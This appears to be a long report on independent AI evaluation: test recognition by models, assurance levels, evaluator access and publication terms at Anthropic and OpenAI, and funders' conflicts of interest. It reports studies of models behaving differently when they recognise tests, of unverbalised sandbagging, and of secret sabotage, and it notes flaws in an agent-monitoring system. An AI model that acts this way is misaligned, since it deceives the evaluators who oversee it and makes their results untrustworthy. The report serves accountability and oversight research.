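*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each beat their company's older ones. On the same scale, an earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models acting as agents. *EvalDetectBench* measured only whether models could recognise a test when asked, and a model with this ability might never use it.

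Some experiments show that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes a project with OpenAI in which researchers edited o3's written reasoning. When they removed passages about being in a test, the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Models may also recognise a test without writing it down. Anthropic found internal signs of unspoken recognition in 6.5 per cent of cases with Claude Mythos Preview, but the model mentioned being in a test in only 0.8 per cent.

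However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. The effect may differ between models or kinds of test, but an outsider using the public interface cannot edit a closed model's reasoning to check.

An invented example shows how much a model's ability to recognise tests could matter. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in 10 per cent of situations, a safe model never does, and a tester runs 50 independent scenarios. A dangerous model that cannot recognise tests has only a 0.5 per cent chance of behaving well in all 50. If it recognises 90 per cent of the scenarios as tests and behaves well in those, its chance rises to about 60 per cent. Someone who initially thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the model was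 dangerous should lower that estimate after a clean result to about 0.1 per cent if the model cannot recognise tests, but only to 13 per cent if it can.

Apollo Research received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo said it could not assess the model properly, and one reason it gave was how strongly the model recognised that it was being tested. Apollo's *Scheming research* confirms that it declined to give a formal assessment. In May, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests at the highest rate it had yet seen. AISI also looks for test recognition. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and studied whether they could tell the tests from real use.

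Apollo wants evaluators to have models' raw reasoning and activations, permission to fine-tune, and any tool the developer uses to make a model treat a test as real. Apollo would benefit from this access, but the o3 result is a good argument for it. Developers can miss things too. Anthropic says in its Opus 4.6 report, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, that "sufficiently subtle unverbalized sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance that the model does not mention) could easily escape one of its checks.

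### Four levels of assurance

A reader who sees that a company "passed an audit" needs to know what the auditors accepted without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Access | What auditors take on trust | What they might conclude | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks or a few months with one system through an API, plus some private information | Most of what the company tells them | "We found no evidence that this system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack." | $300,000 to $600,000 |
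| AAL-2 | Months of grey-box access, internal documents and interviews | The areas they sampled are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving them | "The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules." | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years of white-box access and continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | "The company has carried out no large training runs in secret." | Several million dollars a year |
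| AAL-4 | Continuous checks by several teams, including hardware tests and surprise inspections | Nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | "The company kept to the agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat." | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 with enough investment. They also thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they were uncertain about both dates. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic and Apollo's four-month assessment at OpenAI look closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1.

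At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay, so donors could help fund those audits. But a donor acting alone cannot buy an audit at any of the four levels. Even AAL-1 needs the developer's cooperation, because the auditors test several versions of a model, switch off its filters and see some private information.

European rules might eventually make deeper access normal. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, but that evaluators might need grey-box access to a much more capable model and substantial information about how it works.

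### What outsiders can find without permission

Outsiders using ordinary APIs have worked out hidden details of commercial models, extracted books from them and broken their safeguards in as few as twenty queries, according to studies that Goyal and colleagues cite. Outsiders can therefore sometimes check even a claim about training data. If a model can recite long passages of a book, its developer will struggle to maintain that the book was not in the data, although a failure to extract the book would prove little.

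Outsiders can check much more on open-weight models, because they can fine-tune them and study their activations without the developer's permission. Some of what they find also applies to closed models. Casper and colleagues report that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using an open model.

Public testing is also easy to expand. Ten teams can test a product in ten languages and repeat their tests after every update without negotiating contracts. The developer cannot decline the tests or narrow their scope, so the risk of being caught may discourage false claims more than a review by invitation would. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that may not appear in controlled tests. However, a developer can change or withdraw a model before anyone has repeated a finding, so Charnock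 and colleagues want outsiders to keep access to old versions.

### Legal protection for uninvited testers

A researcher who asks a chatbot for weapons advice a thousand times looks much like a criminal, so the developer may close the researcher's account or sue for breach of its terms of service. A safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects people who test in good faith and follow certain rules.

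HackerOne, a company that helps organisations work with outside security researchers, introduced a safe harbor for AI testing in January 2026. Organisations that adopt it agree not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, to exempt them from some restrictive terms, and to support them if someone else brings a claim over authorised research. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) reports that it is available to HackerOne's customers and covers only AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. A developer that does not want outsiders testing its models can decline to adopt it.

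A legal safe harbour could protect researchers even if the developer objected. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create targeted safe harbours for researchers who follow established good practice, while still allowing anyone harmed by a test to claim compensation. Until such laws exist, a donor who funds uninvited testing should also expect to pay for legal advice, and perhaps for a researcher's defence.

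### Claims a donor can have checked alone

A donor can pay for checks of nearly any claim about how a released product behaves in ordinary use, such as how often it makes mistakes, whether it treats groups of people differently and how it compares with its rivals. The results will be most reliable for tasks like adding up invoices, where the model has little reason to behave differently in a test.

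Testers can only partly check claims about safeguards. They can disprove a claim that a product never gives dangerous help, or measure how often it resists a particular set of attacks, but they cannot rule out a better attack. A donor can also pay experts to look for gaps in the reasoning of a company's published safety report, which requires no access to the model.

The main limits on checking open-weight models are money and skill. A donor could, for example, pay a team to repeat OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss using the team's own data and methods. The team would still have to handle any dangerous results carefully, and it could not check OpenAI's internal records.

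A donor cannot independently determine whether a closed model has dangerous abilities that its filters hide, whether it behaves well only because it recognises tests, or whether the company followed its own rules. A donor can pay evaluators to investigate these questions, but the evaluators need the developer's permission unless a law requires the developer to give them access.

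## What evaluators inside the companies may see and publish

An evaluator that needs a developer's permission usually has to sign an agreement that determines which models and records it can see, which employees it can question and what it can tell the public. These terms don't change if a donor pays the evaluator's salaries. METR takes no payment for assessing risks, but it worked under several different agreements in 2026, and readers learned much more under some than under others.

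### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's Frontier Risk Report examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored its agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. After each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, METR wrote a public report that did not need the companies' approval.

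The pilot was real progress over some earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit its reports for approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits and additions in response to their comments. But METR acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

A company could withdraw at any time before it approved the release of its non-public information, and METR would not announce the withdrawal. Companies received their private reports before giving this approval, so a fifth company could apparently have read its report, disliked it and withdrawn, and readers might never have known. METR's confidentiality policy covers its relationships with developers as well as their unreleased models. Staff use animal codenames such as "playful-panda" for these models, even when everyone in the conversation knows which company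 is involved. The policy also warns staff that confirming they lack access to something can reveal information.

The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public facts. METR told readers about a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Several details that supported its main claims were removed without any note. These cuts made the report less convincing, though not necessarily more favourable to the companies.

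METR is unusually open about why it accepted these terms. It says its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this influenced the offer of a silent exit and its decisions about which cuts to oppose. It objected to relatively few cuts, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' abilities or safety.

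METR stands by its conclusions. Leaving out a weak claim is normally good practice, but an evaluator that is stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones will produce a flattering report. Avoiding comparisons between developers is probably worse for readers. A customer choosing between two developers would want to know which is safer, and a developer has less reason to improve if nobody publishes the ranking.

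One reader commented under METR's post that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." None of the four companies was paying METR a fee, so the pressure on METR came mainly from its need for access.

### Whether readers know what is missing

A cut does less harm if the evaluator can tell readers about it. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

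OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot review, while the public received a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they have not verified the fixes.

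METR and Redwood could say more about the editing of their Hugging Face report. They disclosed that OpenAI had redacted non-public information and that they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's feedback. They also said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing.

For its November report on how fast Anthropic is developing AI, METR spent about eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. The agreement allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR's statement of these terms appears in German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

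Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR therefore gave readers a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and could not discuss. It could not clearly describe some redactions without revealing the information it had to withhold.

METR estimated that development had roughly doubled in speed, but it was very uncertain and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR admitted the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports some disagreement within METR. This uncertainty and disagreement make it harder for readers to trust even a competent evaluator's interpretation,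 and give other experts more reason to want to see the evidence themselves.

In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said METR had "complete independence" to form its own conclusions. Nothing in the terms contradicts him. METR could have published a conclusion that Anthropic disliked, but readers still could not have checked it.

### The dispute over publication

In September, Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Anthropic and OpenAI were both still asking for strict editorial control as recently as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the negotiations quoted by Reuters (via The Indian Express).

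The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to their rivals. Negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Because there are so few skilled evaluators, the second rule could make it hard for each company to find a good team.

Anthropic replied that Reuters' account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that it claimed the right to approve reports only from new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over reports' full text. It said that it redacts confidential information as standard practice and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. METR and Redwood were not free to disclose this in the summer's monitoring exercise, though OpenAI may have been describing its newer contracts.

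The companies' concern about secrets is reasonable, but a fact can be both commercially valuable and important for safety. The amount of computing power used to train a model, for example, could help a competitor work out the company's strategy and help an evaluator judge whether the model is likely to have gained new abilities. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The evaluator's freedom to publish under such a contract depends heavily on who decides what counts as confidential.

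### Six people at Anthropic

By 8 October, Anthropic had become more open in its talks with some evaluators, one person told Reuters. A week later it announced the terms for METR's embedded team. The team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The French technology site Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

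Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work with other companies could leak the design, but says it will generally try to share design details when they matter enough. The six work separately from METR's other staff, including METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic. This separation protects secrets, but it might stop one METR team from warning another about a problem shared by the companies they evaluate.

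Only METR has these terms. Anthropic plans three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge publicly.
- METR's tier adds employee-like access.

SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly, also has more limited publication rights than METR.

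Anthropic has good reason to check that a new evaluator can keep secrets before giving it full access. But the tiers also let Anthropic reward evaluators it likes. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review, so SecureBio has a reason to be tactful in that review, whoever pays its staff.

### Four organisations at OpenAI

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November give each of its four assessors a different task. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce will judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

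In an announcement quoted by ITPro, OpenAI says assessors can use "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each assessor's access depends on its task.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Much like that of Anthropic's own risk teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model design | Selected models, records and staff, with no access to internal Slack messages |
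| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Apollo: secret sabotage. METR: one large training run. Transluce: alignment tests. Goodfire: model internals |
| Duration | From October 2026 | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks. METR and Goodfire: a first phase |
| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed in advance; METR can publicly question cuts | Apollo: confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |
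| Veto | None over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Apollo: needs OpenAI's confirmation to publish what staff say, unless it can establish the finding itself. Transluce: cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Payer | METR takes no fee but has free use of models | METR takes no fee; OpenAI's usual practice is to offer outside assessors payment or free model use |

OpenAI lets METR set its own priorities and choose its own experiments within the training run. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misbehaviour. Mother Jones notes that METR argued in October that independent researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of the company's monitoring systems, but have not settled its scope.

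Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Those messages would let assessors see what employees tell each other when no outsider is asking questions. Someone relying on OpenAI's safety practices and commitments would most want assessors to check that the company follows them, but according to Zvi Mowshowitz, none of the four assessments does this.

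OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for key safety claims. Narrow assessments have some advantages in a pilot, because a team can finish a study of one training run but may finish nothing if told to look at everything. OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and information about how test results affect release decisions. But Altman has not yet kept his promise, because an employee who could not read Slack and needed permission to discuss work with most colleagues would have unusually poor access.

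### What employees can tell assessors

Apollo can publish information from its conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI officially confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for nine days. If OpenAI attests to this, Apollo can report it. If OpenAI declines but Apollo finds a nine-day gap in the system's records, Apollo can still report the gap, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details. If Apollo finds no such records, it cannot publish the engineer's account and can report only that OpenAI declined and what Apollo could not establish as a result.

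The rule guards against honest mistakes, because the engineer may have misremembered the fault or heard about it secondhand. But it also lets the company being examined decide whether some unwelcome facts reach the public.

Readers can still learn something from a refusal. In an invented example, employees mention 100 facts that Apollo cannot establish in any other way, and 20 of them would embarrass OpenAI. OpenAI confirms 90 per cent of the harmless facts and 30 per cent of the embarrassing ones. It therefore refuses to confirm 8 harmless facts and 14 embarrassing ones, so 64 per cent of its refusals concern embarrassing facts. If it instead refused half of all requests at random, only 20 per cent would. OpenAI could make its refusals much less revealing by refusing often and for reasons unrelated to embarrassment.

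Employees also have to be willing to talk. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. But an employee with bad news would have to expect managers to learn about the conversation, and a request for attestation could reveal who supplied the information.

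This is a serious obstacle because a few weeks earlier, around the beginning of October, OpenAI had dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the safety researchers involved in the dispute over contacts with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

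Balesni said OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. According to the three researchers' letter, quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI first said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that the violations included work involving an external evaluator. After the researchers published their letter, OpenAI said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. In that statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant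 breach of trust'*, it denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It also said it was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes and remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

Neither account is detailed enough for outsiders to judge whether the dismissals were fair. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing the secrets it wants to protect. But its statements leave the remaining employees with little idea of what they can safely tell an evaluator, so a cautious employee may say less than the rules allow.

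Evaluators need such help even when they have access to records. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood noticed gaps in the transcripts and received a more complete set of them only on their last visit. An employee who knows which files exist could point out a gap that outsiders would miss. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI has since signed an agreement with METR, but all three researchers consider the November arrangements a retreat from Altman's promise.

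### Measured against the evaluators' own standards

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty business days. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI (about thirty business days) and Apollo's four months (more than eighty) met that guideline, but SecureBio's four days with Astra did not. Twenty days may be enough to test one model, though far too few to examine how a whole company trains and monitors its models.

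The Forum goes further in its September letter on embedded evaluators, asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to these conditions. METR can choose what to publish about risks, incidents and practices, and can publicly object if Anthropic cuts too much. Limiting redactions to agreed categories should also protect more evidence than the terms of the November report, which let Anthropic redact anything non-public. However, information about training and computing power is the kind Anthropic considers commercially sensitive, so even narrow categories could cover some of the most useful evidence.

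Apollo has less control over publication at OpenAI because of the attestation rule, although it can explain what is missing. Transluce faces a larger restriction because it cannot publish results about internal-only models. Outsiders most need an evaluator's findings on these models because they cannot test them themselves. Under its current terms at Anthropic, SecureBio still needs approval to publish.

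Protection from retaliation is the hardest condition to meet while evaluation is voluntary. A company that has promised not to alter a report can still decline to renew the evaluator's access a few months later, and it does not have to say that the report was the reason.

Nobody yet knows how well the embedded arrangements work in practice. As of 23 November, METR's list of updates included no report labelled as the work of its embedded Anthropic team, and Apollo's four months at OpenAI run into 2027. If a company published a strongly critical report, or allowed one with few redactions, and then renewed the evaluator's access, that would be good evidence that the terms protect independence.

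Some critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, say METR is not really independent of Anthropic, because Anthropic has ties to the AI safety movement from which METR came. Their objection would remain even if Anthropic gave METR complete access and redacted nothing.

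## Whether philanthropic money is itself free of a stake

Sacks's objection applies to donors as well as to METR. Some of the largest donors to AI safety own shares in AI companies, and others are close to the people who run them. These ties cast doubt on the assumption, made by people who want donors to pay for checks, that donors neither gain nor lose by the result.

A tie like this is a reason to look for bias, but it does not show bias. For a donor's shares to change a finding, the donor would have to want a more favorable report, and the evaluator would have to guess this, worry about its next grant and soften its findings. Critics have documented many ties but have not identified a finding that changed because of one.

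### Donors who own part of a developer

*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, collects most of the ties that critics mention. It reports that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in May 2021 and is an observer on its board. Tallinn also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants. METR thanks the fund for its recommendations. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists two grants from the fund in 2026 and $600,000 from Tallinn himself in January 2025. An Anthropic investor's money therefore supports Epoch AI, which tests AI models, and probably METR too.

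Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, matters more because he gives more. His foundation, Good Ventures, is the main source of money for Coefficient Giving. According to the essay, this channel has supplied 30 to 40 per cent of all tracked AI safety funding. Moskovitz has also invested in Anthropic, which is a more direct tie than any the essay describes at Coefficient, but the essay does not mention it. If he put his shares into a charity, he would no longer profit personally, but the charity would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well.

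The essay is less reliable on dollar amounts. It gives $336 million as Coefficient's AI safety grants since 2017, and later as its grants to all causes since 2011. It then describes a $37.8 billion pledge as roughly seven times that figure, when it is about 112 times.

The size of a donor's holding matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a donor owns $1 billion of shares in a developer and gives an evaluator $5 million a year. A report that took 1 per cent off the developer's value would cost the donor $10 million, twice the annual grant. A donor with $10 million in a broad fund, 3 per cent of it in the same developer, would lose $3,000. The first donor would also gain if the evaluator embarrassed a competitor, so the evaluator's comparisons between companies deserve particular suspicion.

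The nonprofit SaferAI rates and compares companies' safety practices. According to the essay, Tallinn is its main funder, an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board, and Anthropic consistently comes first among the 12 companies it rates. But SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7. Anthropic could have come first because SaferAI favoured it or because its practices were better than its rivals'. To find out, someone could remove the company names from the evidence and ask people with no tie to Tallinn to score it again on SaferAI's 65 criteria. Raters might still recognise some companies, but a large change in the ranking would be worth investigating.

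### Holden Karnofsky's move to Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025, according to the essay. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, by Bowman and colleagues, lists him as one of its four authors, which confirms that he now works on the company's safety claims.

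The essay found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had directly influenced Coefficient's grants, but it goes too far in saying that no mechanism exists to ensure that it couldn't. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and professional mentors whose interests might overlap with their work, and to update the list at least once a year. Coefficient's lawyers can then recommend telling the people who approve the grant about the overlap, bringing in an independent reviewer, or removing the staff member from the investigation. A grant-maker whom Karnofsky had mentored would have to disclose that relationship if it might affect a grant.

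The policy covers Coefficient's staff but not Moskovitz's investments. It bans staff from trading shares on a restricted list, but the public summary does not mention any requirement to sell shares they already own. Outsiders also cannot see how often anyone has stepped aside from a grant.

METR's review of the sabotage report comes closest to testing whether the tie mattered. Open Philanthropy gave METR's predecessor about $1.5 million in 2022, according to the essay. One of Open Philanthropy's founders co-wrote the argument METR was checking. METR still listed significant problems, and Anthropic revised the report. A few METR staff had also commented informally on earlier drafts, so METR was to a small extent reviewing its own advice.

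METR was just as willing to criticise Anthropic the following year, when Anthropic could still veto publication. The *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes two major disagreements about Claude Opus 4.6. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals. It also objected that the main evidence for limits on what the model could do on its own was a survey of 16 employees. METR still agreed, as in 2025, that the overall risk was very low. A completely captured evaluator would be very unlikely to publish these criticisms, but they do not rule out some leniency in the final judgement.

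### Gifts from employees who own shares

In January 2026 Anthropic's seven co-founders announced that they would give away 80 per cent of their wealth. By the essay's own estimate, the pledge might be worth $37.8 billion. The pledge names no recipients, but the essay predicts that much of the money will pass through the same network of donors that already funds AI safety. If that is right, evaluators could soon depend on donors whose ability to give rises and falls with Anthropic's share price.

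METR once accepted some of this risk. Its old limit, set out in a fundraising post, *FYI*, kept gifts from AI companies' employees below half of its funding, but a 49 per cent share would still have been enough to make METR hesitate to upset those donors.

METR's present ban covers donations made "by or at the direction of" such employees. The words "at the direction of" matter because wealthy Americans often give through donor-advised funds, which take a donor's money or shares and later send money to charities the donor suggests. Without those words, an employee could have donated to METR through a fund without technically breaking the rule.

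METR's stated rule does not mention former employees who kept their shares, or outside investors such as Tallinn. Pooled funds, such as those METR thanks Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden for money from, are a harder case. If an Anthropic engineer gave to a pooled fund and its managers independently chose METR, the engineer would not have directed the gift, and METR might never learn of the engineer's contribution.

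AVERI accepts gifts from current and former employees of AI companies. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Brundage's defence that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That is plausible, since employees who support tougher audits are usually acting against their own interests as shareholders. AVERI conducts no audits itself, so its donors cannot influence a verdict on any one company, but they could influence the standards it recommends for all of them.

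### How four organisations handle conflicts

Under its conflict of interest policy, METR tries to remove conflicts where it can and promises that its reports on companies will disclose any that remain. The promise covers "unmitigated" conflicts, so METR may not have to mention one that it thinks it has dealt with. Its 2025 review of Anthropic, for example, describes METR's access in detail but does not say whether the reviewers had personal ties to the report's authors. Readers cannot tell whether there were no such ties or METR considered them harmless.

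METR uses its free access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a company that withdrew access would hurt more than one project. METR also receives money from AISI, and it earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI. Governments pay METR for different reasons than donors do, which makes it less dependent on donors. But the AI Office can fine the companies that METR assesses, so some of them might become more guarded with METR's staff.

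Apollo Research, by contrast, asks developers to pay market rates. It refuses payment that depends on the result and accepts no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation. These norms still leave Apollo with a reason to please developers that might hire it again. The ban on investments became more important in January 2026, when Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a type of company that can have shareholders but must pursue a stated public purpose. The norms do not mention investors who also own shares in AI companies.

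Epoch AI lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It asks six questions before accepting a partner, including whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that donors do not subsidise companies. It also promises to disclose sponsorship and data-access agreements, the kind of information it disclosed late in the FrontierMath case.

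Epoch also keeps part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It reasons that if AI advances quickly, the shares will gain value when Epoch's work matters most. This is sensible financial planning, but it gives Epoch a small reason to hope the industry does well.

| Organisation | Money from developers | Gifts from their employees | Another tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | No fees or gifts, but substantial free use of models | Refuses them | Income from AISI and the European AI Office |
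| AVERI | None among its named funders | Accepts them below executive level | A gift from an AI insurer |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees, but no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates | Not mentioned in its published norms | A corporate form that allows shareholders |
| Epoch AI | Fees for research and evaluations | Not mentioned in its rules on partners | Its own AI shares |

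AVERI's funders include AIUC, an insurer that also sells audits, and Fathom, which campaigns for licensed checkers. Both would benefit if the law required more checking. AVERI endorsed the bill that became Illinois' SB 315, which from 2028 will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Auditing is AVERI's whole purpose, so it would probably have supported the bill without either donor. But donors can also have a stake in checkers finding that companies need more scrutiny.

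### Colleagues and friends

Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI and led its policy research, and METR's Beth Barnes also worked there. Former employees know which records exist and which official explanations to doubt, so an evaluator with no former employees on staff would miss a great deal. But these people may also have friends at the company or still own shares in it.

Evaluators' future jobs may matter more than their past ones. METR's *Careers* advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI companies, and such salaries reduce the temptation to leave. But a developer can also offer shares that might make an engineer rich, so some evaluators may still hope to work for one, whoever pays them now.

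Grant-makers move in the same social circles as the evaluators they fund. Coefficient says that many of its staff have close personal ties to organisations and communities that benefit from its grants. These ties help it learn which evaluators are competent, but they also make it awkward to stop funding a friend's organisation. That awkwardness would protect a bad evaluator, whether it was too harsh or too lenient.

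### A bias towards alarm

METR says humanity could lose control of AI systems and the world needs "evidence-backed early warnings". Many of its donors presumably agree. A frightening finding makes an evaluator's work look urgent, while a series of reassuring ones might lead donors to give elsewhere. Friendship with a company's staff would bias the evaluator in the opposite direction. The two biases need not cancel out, because an evaluator could exaggerate the danger from AI in general and still be more lenient with the company where its friends work.

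METR's published conclusions are not uniformly alarming. It judged Anthropic's sabotage risk to be low in 2025 and very low in 2026, and it did not find that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached OpenAI's most dangerous level for self-improvement. A stronger test of bias would give the same ambiguous transcripts to evaluators who fear an AI catastrophe and to others who doubt it, without saying which company's model produced them. If the worried evaluators found misbehaviour much more often, the difference would show how much the verdict depended on the evaluator.

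Shared beliefs can also determine which checks happen. After Coefficient declined a $1 million request from Coordinal Research, an AI safety platform, Coordinal's founder wrote that there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". A rejected applicant is not neutral, but if one funder thinks that AI systems escaping human control is the greatest danger, evaluators will propose tests for that and perhaps neglect unreliable medical software. Their findings could then all be accurate but give a lopsided picture overall. The founder also wrote that Coefficient has begun to recruit founders for organisations it thinks are missing, which gives it still more influence over what outsiders check.

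### What the remedies would fix

Having many donors protects an evaluator from losing most of its income if it displeases one of them. METR names more than a dozen donors. Epoch, by contrast, lists amounts for $50.1 million in donations, of which about $47.8 million came from Coefficient. The list leaves out gifts below $70,000, and Epoch also earns fees, but losing Coefficient would threaten much of its work.

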